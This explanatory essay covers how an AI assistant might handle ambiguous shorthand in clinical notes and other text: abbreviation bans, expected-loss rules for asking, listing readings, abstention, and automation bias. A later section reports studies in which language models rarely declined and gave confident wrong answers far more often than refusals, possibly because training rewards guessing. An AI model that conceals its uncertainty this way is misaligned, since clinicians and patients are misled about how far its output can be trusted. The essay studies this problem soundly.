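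The control group improved unexpectedly. Its members worked alongside interns who saw the alerts and may have picked up their habits. If so, comparing the other groups with the control group understates the alerts' effect. That would not explain why forced correction worked better than auto-correction, since both of those groups saw alerts. But the trial was small, and it measured what interns wrote rather than harm to patients.

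An assistant that silently changes "QD" to "daily" is like the auto-correction software, except that the software showed interns what it had changed. The document is safer, but the doctor may keep writing "QD" when not using the assistant. Asking the doctor for the full term might teach more, but it would interrupt them each time.

Prompts that doctors can ignore may also help. In 2019, Nepean Hospital in Sydney emailed its junior doctors about the risks of abbreviations and showed them how to set up prompts that would expand 11 common ones as they typed. A sample of 200 discharge letters from before the email contained 1,668 abbreviations, and a second sample about nine months later contained 1,093. But at least four fifths of the fall came from abbreviations outside the 11, so the warning may have mattered more than the prompts. The hospital had no control group, and nobody recorded how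 many doctors used the prompts. The Nepean paper also cites a stricter approach at a Saudi hospital, which cut abbreviation use by 65% with an extensive education programme followed by a hospital-wide ban.

### The pharmacist's query

When an order contains banned or unclear shorthand, a pharmacist or nurse holds it, asks the prescriber what it means, and records the answer before acting. This is the human equivalent of an assistant's clarifying question.

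Hospitals differ in what triggers the query. ISMP requires one when the reader is uncertain. A pharmacist who receives an order for 2 g of "MS" would have little doubt that it means magnesium sulfate, because 2 g of morphine would be a massive overdose, so ISMP's rule might not require a call. Other hospitals act on any banned abbreviation. Govern reported in *VUMC cracks down on problem-prone medical abbreviations* that Vanderbilt's pharmacies began in 2004 to treat any prescription containing one as illegible and reject it. Vanderbilt's rule sends back some orders whose meaning is obvious, but it also catches orders that a reader would confidently misread.

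The burden of these queries is harder to establish than the number of violations, because inspectors counted abbreviations, not phone calls. ISMP acknowledges that tracking down a meaning wastes time and sometimes delays care. The Nepean paper cites a 2021 Australian study in which 60% of general practitioners said they spent excessive time clarifying abbreviations in hospital letters. That figure is self-reported, doesn't measure minutes per query, and comes from doctors outside the hospital, who probably find it harder to reach the writer than a hospital pharmacist does.

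Even inside a hospital, the writer may be hard to reach. Nisson described doctors who gave a nurse a spoken order as they walked past and left before the nurse could read it back. Queries can also strain working relationships, because a pharmacist or nurse has to tell a doctor, who is often busy with another patient, that an order is unacceptable. Brunetti wanted medical directors to speak to doctors who repeatedly used banned forms and, if necessary, restrict their privileges, which could make a pharmacist's call about an abbreviation feel like an accusation.

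An assistant's question avoids some of this. The doctor who typed "MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h" is probably still at the keyboard and can answer in one or two words, and a question from software feels less like a rebuke. This advantage disappears when the user did not write the note, since a ward clerk who pastes in yesterday's order would have to find the doctor, just as a pharmacist would.

### Rules for an assistant

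The safety bodies' position suggests two rules for an assistant, one for what it writes and one for what it reads.

The assistant should never produce a form on either list. It should write "4 units", "daily" and "0.5 mg", and give drug names in full. People abbreviate to save time, but software can write the full term just as easily. The rule also limits when the assistant can leave a term as written. Copying "MS" into a new order would produce a banned form, so the assistant has to establish the meaning first.

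The assistant should also treat listed shorthand in an order as a reason to check, but asking about every entry would produce pointless questions. "QD" in typed text means daily, and an assistant that asked about it would soon annoy its users. It would be more practical to replace typed shorthand that has one clear meaning and ask about shorthand that has several, such as "MS", "D/C" or "TAC". The assistant would have to be more careful with scanned or handwritten orders. In deciding whether to ask, it should also consider whether the possible readings would lead to different care.

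Unlike the assistant's own judgement, a list works even when the assistant is confident. A model that has learned only one meaning of "TAC" may expand it without hesitation, but a program that checks each order against ISMP's list would still flag it. The safety lists are incomplete, however. The catalogue by Grossman Liu and colleagues has more than 100,000 abbreviations, and "FSH", which can mean a hormone or a Minnesota hospital, is on neither safety list.

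A hospital also can't simply keep adding entries. In the first set of Nepean letters, 49% of the different abbreviations appeared only once, and the paper suggests that individual doctors had made up many of the rare ones. It instead proposes a glossary in which each abbreviation has exactly one meaning, and a ban on any abbreviation outside it. An assistant could expand the abbreviations in the glossary and ask about the rest, but it would have to ask a great many questions if doctors ignored the ban.

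### Where a ban cannot help

Rajkomar and colleagues raise the main objection, that a ban does nothing for existing notes. The assistant often has nobody to ask about these, so it has to choose a reading, show several or leave the term unchanged.

The policy also depends on institutions that most users of a general-purpose assistant don't have. Hospitals have inspectors who can fail them and pharmacists who can refuse orders, yet many still did not comply. A patient reading her own record at home has no pharmacist to consult. A software manager who types "check the LOC again before Friday" has broken no rule, and neither safety list would prompt the assistant to ask what "LOC" means.

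## Asking when the possible readings lead to different actions

Whether an assistant should ask the software manager what "LOC" means depends on the task. If the manager only wants the typing errors in the message fixed, the result is the same whether "LOC" means lines of code or letter of credit. But if the manager wants the assistant to do the checking, it would check different documents depending on the reading. Supporters of selective clarification would have the assistant ask only when the readings lead to different actions and acting on the wrong one is likely to cause more trouble than asking.

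Under this policy, the assistant doesn't ask about ambiguity that makes no practical difference. "Refer to PT" can mean physical therapy or a physical therapist, but the patient gets the same appointment either way. The assistant should ask about the night nurse's "MS" because each reading calls for different checks.

### Where the idea comes from

The underlying trade-off comes from work on machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when such a machine should abstain from classifying a pattern. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states that the machine should abstain when the expected loss from classifying is greater than the loss from abstaining. For example, if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0.05 for abstaining, the machine should abstain whenever its best guess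 has less than a 95% chance of being right.

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to software that could also ask its user a question. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted that, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program chose the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. These invented values show how it works:

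| Option | Value if the user wants to schedule | Value if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If there is a 50% chance that the user wants the calendar, asking has an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing and 0.5 for opening the calendar. Asking is best when the probability is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above it the program should open the calendar. These thresholds change with the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before opening one.

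Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, choose which question to ask by estimating the value of each one. They multiply the usefulness of each possible answer by its probability and add up the results. One of their examples is a forum post from someone who needs help configuring Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer affects the advice. Asking the make of their wifi card is unhelpful because it is irrelevant. Asking whether they run one exact version on one type of processor is too narrow, because the helper would learn very little from a "no". For the same reason, "Is MS magnesium sulfate?" is a worse question for the doctor than one that offers all three likely readings.

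Rao and Daumé trained their model on about 62,000 forum posts, and it ranked questions better than the baselines when experts judged the results. But the model measures a question's usefulness by how complete the post becomes. It has no term for the harm a wrong action might do, which matters most in a drug order.

### The rule

The rule for shorthand needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the assistant's preferred reading is right.
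- *L* is the loss if the assistant acts on a wrong reading and nobody catches the error.
- *d* is the probability that a downstream check, such as a pharmacist's review, catches the error before it does harm.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and lost concentration. It must be in the same units as *L*.

If the assistant acts without asking, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The error then gets past the check with probability 1 − *d* and costs *L*. The expected loss from acting is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. If the assistant asks and the answer settles the matter, the only cost is *c*. It should therefore ask when:

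(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* > *c*

This is equivalent to asking whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/((1 − *d*)*L*). It is Chow's rule, except that the assistant asks a question instead of abstaining and discounts errors that someone else will catch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncaught error does 1,000 units of harm, asking a question does 2, and the pharmacist catches 90% of errors. A wrong guess then does 100 units of harm on average, so the confidence threshold for going ahead without asking is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. If the assistant is 95% sure, guessing has an expected harm of 5, so it should ask. If it is 99% sure, the expected harm is 1, so it should go ahead. Without the pharmacist, the threshold rises to 0.998, and an assistant that is 99% sure should ask.

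The pharmacist's check lets the assistant ask less often, but it does not make the borderline cases safer. In 1,000 orders where the assistant is exactly 98% sure, it gets 20 wrong. The pharmacist catches 18 of them and two reach patients. Without a pharmacist, the assistant goes ahead only when it is at least 99.8% sure. At that threshold, two errors per 1,000 orders also reach patients. The user answers fewer questions when there is a pharmacist because the pharmacist takes on the work of looking for the 20 errors.

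The formula also assigns no cost to an error that the pharmacist catches, although the pharmacist still has to phone the doctor. If each of those calls costs 20, the average cost of a wrong reading rises from 100 to 118 and the threshold rises slightly, to 0.983.

### When the answer may not help

The user may not know what the shorthand means. Let *r* be the probability that the question resolves the matter. If it doesn't, the assistant has paid for the question and still has to guess, so the expected cost of asking is *c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Comparing this with the loss from acting straight away gives a new rule, which is to ask when:

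*r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* > *c*

In the pharmacist example, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.96 if the user can answer half the time, and to 0.80 if they can answer one time in ten.

A wrong answer from the user is worse than "I don't know", because the assistant will probably act on it. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that adapt to their users, accounts for wrong answers by assuming that users give them at a fixed rate. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, an agent that always asks has an expected loss equal to the loss from asking plus the user's error rate. Suppose a ward clerk misidentifies 5% of the abbreviations in other people's notes. An assistant that is 97% sure of a reading would then make more mistakes by deferring to the clerk than by relying on its own judgement, so asking would increase its expected loss even if the question itself added none.

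### When one mistake is much worse than the other

The rule so far treats all wrong readings as equally harmful. Suppose the software manager's company also exports machinery, and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that "LOC" means lines of code and a 10% chance that it means letter of credit. If it counts the code when the manager meant the letter, the letter may expire unnoticed, a harm we score as 1,000. If it checks the letter when the manager meant the code, somebody wastes a little time, which we score as 50. These numbers are also invented.

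Counting the code has an expected loss of 10% of 1,000, or 100. Checking the letter has an expected loss of 90% of 50, or 45, so it is the better guess even though it relies on the less likely reading. Asking is better than guessing if the loss from asking is less than 45. If there are more than two readings, the assistant can calculate the expected loss from each possible action in the same way and compare the smallest with the loss from asking.

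The assistant might also be able to check both the code and the letter, which could cause less trouble than either guessing or asking. In uncertain cases, Horvitz similarly recommends doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose.

### "MS" in three requests

An assistant may need to ask about an abbreviation in one request but not when the same abbreviation appears in another. Suppose an obstetrician asks an assistant to draft an order from the note "continue MS overnight" for a patient receiving both morphine and magnesium. In another conversation, a patient asks what "MS" meant in a five-year-old hospital letter. In a third, a family doctor wants a summary for a neurologist, and the notes contain "MS stable since last visit", which could mean multiple sclerosis or mental status.

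The table applies the rule to invented numbers, with a question always costing 2. The expected saving is *r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

| Request | Possible question | *p* | *L* | *d* | *r* | Expected saving | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug order | "Morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate?" | 0.70 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 28.5 | Yes |
| Patient's old letter | "Which meaning of MS is intended?" | 0.80 | 200 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | No |
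| Patient's old letter | "Which clinic sent the letter?" | 0.80 | 200 | 0 | 0.70 | 28 | Yes |
| Specialist's summary | "Multiple sclerosis or mental status?" | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

The assistant should ask about the drug order even though a pharmacist will review it, because an error could be serious and the doctor can answer at once. If the note had said "MS 2 g", the dose would have made the meaning clear and the assistant would not have needed to ask.

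The patient can't say which meaning the hospital intended, so asking her that would waste her time. She can probably say which clinic sent the letter, and that may be enough to settle the meaning. Rao and Daumé's point about choosing a question the person can answer matters most here. Nobody will review the assistant's reply before she reads it, and a wrong reading could make her think she has a disease she doesn't have.

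With these numbers, asking about the neurologist's summary is not worthwhile, even though the assistant is only 90% sure of its reading, because the neurologist will examine the patient and would probably notice an error. The neurologist is less likely to notice if the assistant changes "MS stable" to "mental status stable", since the summary then gives no sign that the original was ambiguous. If this cuts the chance of catching an error from 90% to 50%, the expected saving from asking rises to 4.75 and the question becomes worthwhile.

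The pharmacist has the same difficulty. An order for "MS" may prompt a phone call, but an order for "magnesium sulfate" looks complete. The rate at which pharmacists catch ambiguous orders would therefore overestimate how often they would catch an assistant's silent guesses. An assistant that decides not to ask can still state its reading or keep the original term, and either could help the next reader notice a mistake.

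### Tests with language models

Researchers have built this kind of calculation, known as value of information, into language-model assistants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model assign probabilities to what the user might want, predict how the user would answer each possible question, and re-estimate the probabilities after each predicted answer. A question's value was the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a fixed penalty per question. The assistant asked the most valuable question, repeated the calculation after the answer, and acted once no question had a positive value.

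One test combined a game of guessing animals with medical diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess, but each question carried the same penalty in both, so the assistant had more reason to keep asking about the diagnosis. Across several tasks and question penalties, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, worked well only if the researchers chose the right threshold for each task and penalty.

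The method did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 1.38 at the second-highest penalty, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant can follow the correct rule and still ask too many questions if it overestimates how useful the answers will be.

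*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on ambiguous general-knowledge questions. It compared this method with two others that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not that uncertainty affected the quality of the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, the other two methods produced answers of about the same quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This supports asking only about differences in meaning that affect the quality of the answer.

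In a second task, an assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, the method satisfied about half of the preferences. An assistant that always asked satisfied almost the same share but asked 11 times as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the assistant after it had answered. Their method then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections, while every other method needed more. Easy corrections reduce the need for questions, as a downstream check does. An assistant that drafts a letter can often rely on the doctor to correct it, but a correction to a drug order has to come before the nurse gives the drug.

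Neither paper tested professional shorthand, and in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments a language model simulated the users. The results show that the calculation can work when the downsides are known, but not how much a question burdens a busy doctor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that build general-purpose assistants publish guidance that resembles selective clarification, but without numbers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the commentary *On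 OpenAI's Model Spec*.

That passage about assumptions comes from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI last updated the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe small edits and changes to the guidance on teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits, but mention no change to the guidance on clarifying questions. The notes also describe principles for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025. An agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones. Choosing a reversible action lowers *L* in the rule, so the assistant needs to ask fewer questions.

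Misread shorthand can overlap two of the Model Spec's categories of risk. The document treats the desktop example as a misunderstanding of the task, for which it recommends asking questions. It lists incorrect medication dosages as execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, and for these it recommends expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual mistakes. An assistant that reads "MS" as the wrong drug has misunderstood the request, but the result looks like a medication error. If the assistant classed it as an execution error, it might check its medical facts carefully and never ask the doctor what "MS" meant.

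Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally relies on good judgement rather than strict rules. It says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. This guidance turns on how ambiguous the request is, while OpenAI's turns on whether the assistant's action rests on an assumption. For "refer to PT", OpenAI's wording gives a clearer reason not to ask, because both readings lead to the same referral.

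These documents describe intended behaviour, and models do not always follow them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time in the company's own tests, but this figure covers all the model's behaviour, including tone and personality.

### Whether the rule needs exact numbers

Critics can object that nobody knows the numbers. Hospitals have no agreed measure of the harm from giving magnesium instead of morphine, and the burden of a question is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to each question and acknowledge that modelling a user's mental effort is an open research problem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it happens. A question about "MS" probably disrupts the doctor less while they are writing the order than ten minutes later, when they are with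 another patient.

Rough numbers may be enough, however. In the pharmacist example, halving the loss from an uncaught error moves the threshold from 0.98 to 0.96, and doubling it moves the threshold to 0.99, so the assistant would make the same decision in most cases. Misjudging the loss by a factor of ten matters much more, because it moves the threshold to 0.80 or 0.998. The assistant therefore needs to distinguish a drug order from a reading summary, but it doesn't need an exact estimate of the loss from an error in either.

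Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, without giving every outcome a value. A hospital could do this for two categories of text. For orders and instructions that someone will carry out, the assistant would ask unless something in the context, such as a dose, ruled out the other readings. For text that a knowledgeable person will read and can easily correct, it would usually continue without asking. This would produce some unnecessary questions about orders. Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off in general terms in its constitution, which says that clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical.

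The hospital should probably set the confidence threshold above which an assistant acts on an order without asking. LookOut let users choose their own threshold, which was reasonable because the same person dealt with both the needless questions and the unwanted calendars. With a drug order, the doctor answers the questions but the patient is harmed by an error, so a doctor who finds the questions annoying has a reason to set the threshold too low.

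A harder objection is that the rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to readings that are right only 90% of the time. In the pharmacist example, it would calculate an expected loss of 1 and go ahead. The true expected loss is 10, so it should have asked. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence was reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more.

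*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images. A hospital could similarly require more confidence before an assistant expands "MS" to magnesium sulfate than before it expands "BP" to blood pressure. To set these thresholds well, the hospital would need records of the assistant's past errors, and it would have few examples of rare readings.

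No threshold helps if the model hasn't learned the right reading, as when it has learned "FSH" only as a hormone. A hospital that used the two categories would therefore also need a list of ambiguous terms. When an order contained a listed term, the assistant would stop and check whether the context ruled out the other readings.

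## Stating a reading, listing several, or leaving the term as written

An assistant that is unsure what a term such as "MS" means has options besides guessing silently or asking. Some people think it can usually finish the task and show the user which terms it was unsure of.

### Where each response fits

A stated reading works best when the user is present and knows the right answer. For example, the assistant can draft the whole letter and write above it, "I took MS to mean multiple sclerosis." The doctor who wrote the note can check that line quickly. In the expected-loss rule, the line raises the chance of catching a wrong reading, but only if the doctor sees it. She will probably notice one assumption at the top but may skip a list of sixteen at the bottom.

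A short list of readings suits a user who wants information and doesn't know what the writer meant. The assistant could tell the patient with the five-year-old letter that "MS" probably means multiple sclerosis if a neurology clinic sent it. If the term appears in a list of drugs she received in hospital, it is more likely to mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. She can then check which description fits the letter.

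Keeping the original term beside its expansion helps when other people will read the text. A neurologist who reads "mental status [MS] stable" can see that the assistant expanded an ambiguous term. Drug orders are an exception, because "morphine sulfate (MS)" would put a banned abbreviation back into the order. The assistant could link to the original note instead.

Abstention with a flag means leaving the term as written and marking it for a person to resolve. It suits cases where the assistant has no plausible reading of the shorthand, such as "WOALS", or where nobody is available to answer a question while the work runs. The physicians in Google's comparison also left some abbreviations unexpanded.

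### Answering every reading at once

An assistant has to think of readings before it can list them, and models do this poorly without special training. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to reply to an ambiguous request with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. One request, which the model had to turn into a database query, was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading gives a query that returns different films. The ideal reply contains both queries and explains what each one assumes.

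Nobody had to write out the interpretations for training. Each example paired a request with its valid answers, of which there could be one or several. The model, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, wrote 16 replies to each request, and training reinforced the replies that earned a higher reward. There were two rewards:

- If the request was ambiguous, the reward was the share of valid answers that the reply contained. With two valid answers, a reply that gave both earned 1 and a reply that gave one earned 0.5.
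- If the request was clear, the reward was the share of the reply's answers that were right. A reply that gave the right answer and two unnecessary ones earned a third.

The training data contained far more clear requests than ambiguous ones, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, the model mostly learned to give a single answer.

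They tested the model on questions about short passages (Abg-CoQA), on database requests (Ambrosia), and on AmbiQT, a set of requests for real databases that it had not seen in training. The table shows how often a reply to an ambiguous request contained every valid answer. The untrained models had instructions to look for several interpretations.

| Model | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
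| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, untrained | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 14.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The small trained model did far better on Ambrosia than much larger general-purpose models, though only the small model had trained on similar requests. In a sample of ambiguous examples, human judges found that about 90% of its interpretations explained the answers they came with.

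The trained model also gave many unnecessary alternatives. On clear questions about passages, only 40.7% of its answers matched the right one. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical work, extra interpretations are better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. That is reasonable for a single term, but a clinical note may contain sixteen abbreviations, which at two readings each would give 65,536 versions of the note. An assistant would have to list readings term by term, and only for the few terms that matter.

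Saparina and Lapata also compared their lists with clarifying questions. A model asked an open question, a larger model wrote all the replies that users might give, and the first model answered each of them. The best version recovered every valid answer for 63.4% of the ambiguous Ambrosia requests, compared with 74.1% for the list. This doesn't show that users are better off with lists, because the users were simulated, the models had no training in asking questions, and a real user needs only the answer to the question they meant.

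The researchers did not test which format people prefer. They suggest combining the two formats by offering the interpretations as multiple-choice options and letting users type a reply if none fits. For the night nurse's instruction, the doctor would see one draft each for mental status, morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate, and could pick one or type another meaning. None of the tests used professional shorthand.

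### When nobody is there to ask

An assistant that processes a hospital's old records overnight cannot ask anyone until the morning. It could expand the clear terms, leave the doubtful ones as written and queue them for staff, though the queue is useful only if the assistant flags the right terms. At the rate Hier and colleagues found, the 1,618 neurology notes would contain about 25,600 expansions, so flagging 1% of them would leave about 256 terms to check.

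Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested whether models decline to answer when they should. They gave the models questions that trained staff normally answer for a national cardiology registry by reading patients' records. In the main part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the easier ones. The researchers told the models to answer when confident and decline when not. The test covered 232 questions and 25 patients. Some questions did not apply to every patient, which left 4,214 question–patient pairs.

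Two certified registry staff answered the same questions independently. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Before seeing the models' output, they sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
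| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a drug | 62 | 96.1% |
| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | The patient's sex | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physiologic value | Haemoglobin level | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the visit to the catheterisation lab | 22 | 76.6% |
| Event timing | Time of arrival | 4 | 62.0% |

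The models declined to answer only 43 times, or 1% of the time. The rate rose with difficulty, but only from 0.2% for medication and event flags to 4.9% for event timing. Overall, wrong answers outnumbered refusals by about nine to one, so even if every refusal was justified, staff who checked only the refusals would have seen about a tenth of the items that needed their attention.

Matheson and colleagues suggest that training may explain this. If developers grade a model only on whether it gives the right answer, a model that guesses scores better than one that admits it doesn't know. Their accuracy figures for single questions are rough because the study had few patients. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. The hardest questions often involved conflicting documents, such as a triage note and a nursing note with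 different arrival times. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models follow an instruction to decline than of how well they handle abbreviations.

Models show the same reluctance in exam-style tests. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested models on MedQAbstain, a benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed and the option "I abstain" added. They described abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself.

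A model faces a similar problem with unfamiliar local shorthand, such as "FSH" for the Minnesota hospital, when every reading it can think of may be wrong. But multiple-choice questions normally include a right answer, so these tests may exaggerate how often a model would guess in ordinary text.

Instructions can reduce the problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models similar questions with the correct answer removed and allowed them to abstain. On average, the models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged abstention cut this to 48%. With that prompt, four of the models lost little accuracy on questions that had a correct answer, while Grok 3 lost more.

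Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended health questions that lacked important context. The models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases when the question contained no sign of danger, but in only 5% to 36% when it was urgent. This suggests that models would also answer too readily when given ambiguous shorthand such as "MS stable", which looks routine whichever meaning the writer intended.

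Developers can also make abstention an explicit choice. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an abstain option to medical questions consistently led to safer abstention, while larger models and more advanced prompting helped little. An overnight system could therefore let the model mark a term "unresolved" instead of choosing one of its possible readings. Models seldom took a similar option in MedQAbstain, however, so the hospital should not rely on it alone.

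Newer models vary in how well they recognise their limits. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A confident wrong answer loses points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, while Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising when to hand a case to a human. Several other models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

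### Whether readers catch the mistake

Showing uncertainty helps only if the user notices it and can judge the assistant's reading. The experiments below show how doctors treat AI drafts and suggestions, though none tested a line such as "I took MS to mean multiple sclerosis".

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. A doctor's review may therefore be a weak check on a silent guess.

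Doctors may also follow a wrong suggestion when they would have been right without it, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An assistant that expands "BP" correctly many times could build similar trust before it gets "MS" wrong.

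Training in AI may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared doctors given some wrong advice with doctors given only correct advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group's advice contained errors in three of six cases, and its diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the second group. Some of the gap may be due to the first group not getting correct advice in those three cases.

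Listing several possibilities does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

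When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists shown a single wrong diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. Still, it suggests that people may treat the top item on a ranked list as a recommendation, so an assistant should perhaps avoid ranking readings when it has little reason to prefer one.

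Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, while the list made no clear difference. A stated reading might similarly be easier to check if it included the reason, as in "I took MS to mean magnesium sulfate because the note mentions pre-eclampsia." But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cautions that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

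These experiments probably overstate the problem for a doctor checking shorthand in her own note. The radiologists had to work out a diagnosis, whereas she already knows what she meant by "MS". According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. Checking the assistant's reading is harder for a ward clerk working from someone else's note, and for a patient. Telling the patient that the assistant "took MS to mean multiple sclerosis" could frighten her, and she might have no way to check it unless the assistant also explains what to look for in the letter.

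Doctors may also rely on AI less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a wrong one.

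### Orders need a single reading

An assistant can list three possible meanings of "MS" for a patient, who doesn't have to act on any of them, but a nurse needs to know which one an order means before carrying it out. If the assistant sent the night nurse a version for each reading, she would have to decide what the doctor meant, with less information than the doctor has.

The doctor therefore has to settle the meaning before the order reaches the nurse. Stating one reading could work if the software made her confirm it before sending, but she might approve it without thinking. Making her choose from the possible drafts, with none preselected, would probably be safer. If she has already gone home, the assistant should hold the order and alert a nurse or pharmacist, who can call her or the doctor covering for her.

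## How often misread shorthand harms patients

The rule for when to ask depends on how much harm a wrong reading does and how often someone catches the mistake before it does harm. The examples so far used invented numbers for both. The best real figures come from hospital error reports, in which injuries from shorthand are rare. But those hospitals had pharmacists and nurses checking orders, and staff could report only the errors they noticed.

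### The MEDMARX reports

The largest set of reports comes from MEDMARX, a programme through which American hospitals reported medication errors in a standard format. *Abbreviations formally linked to medication errors*, a study led by the pharmacist Luigi Brunetti, examined 643,151 errors that 682 facilities reported from 2004 to 2006 and attributed 29,974 of them (4.7%) to abbreviations. About 39% of those reports did not make clear which abbreviation had caused the error, so the researchers analysed the other 18,153.

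They found harm to a patient in 54 of those, or 0.3%. Hospital staff had graded each event on a standard scale from A to I:

| Category | What happened | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Something could have caused an error, but no error occurred | 28.0% |
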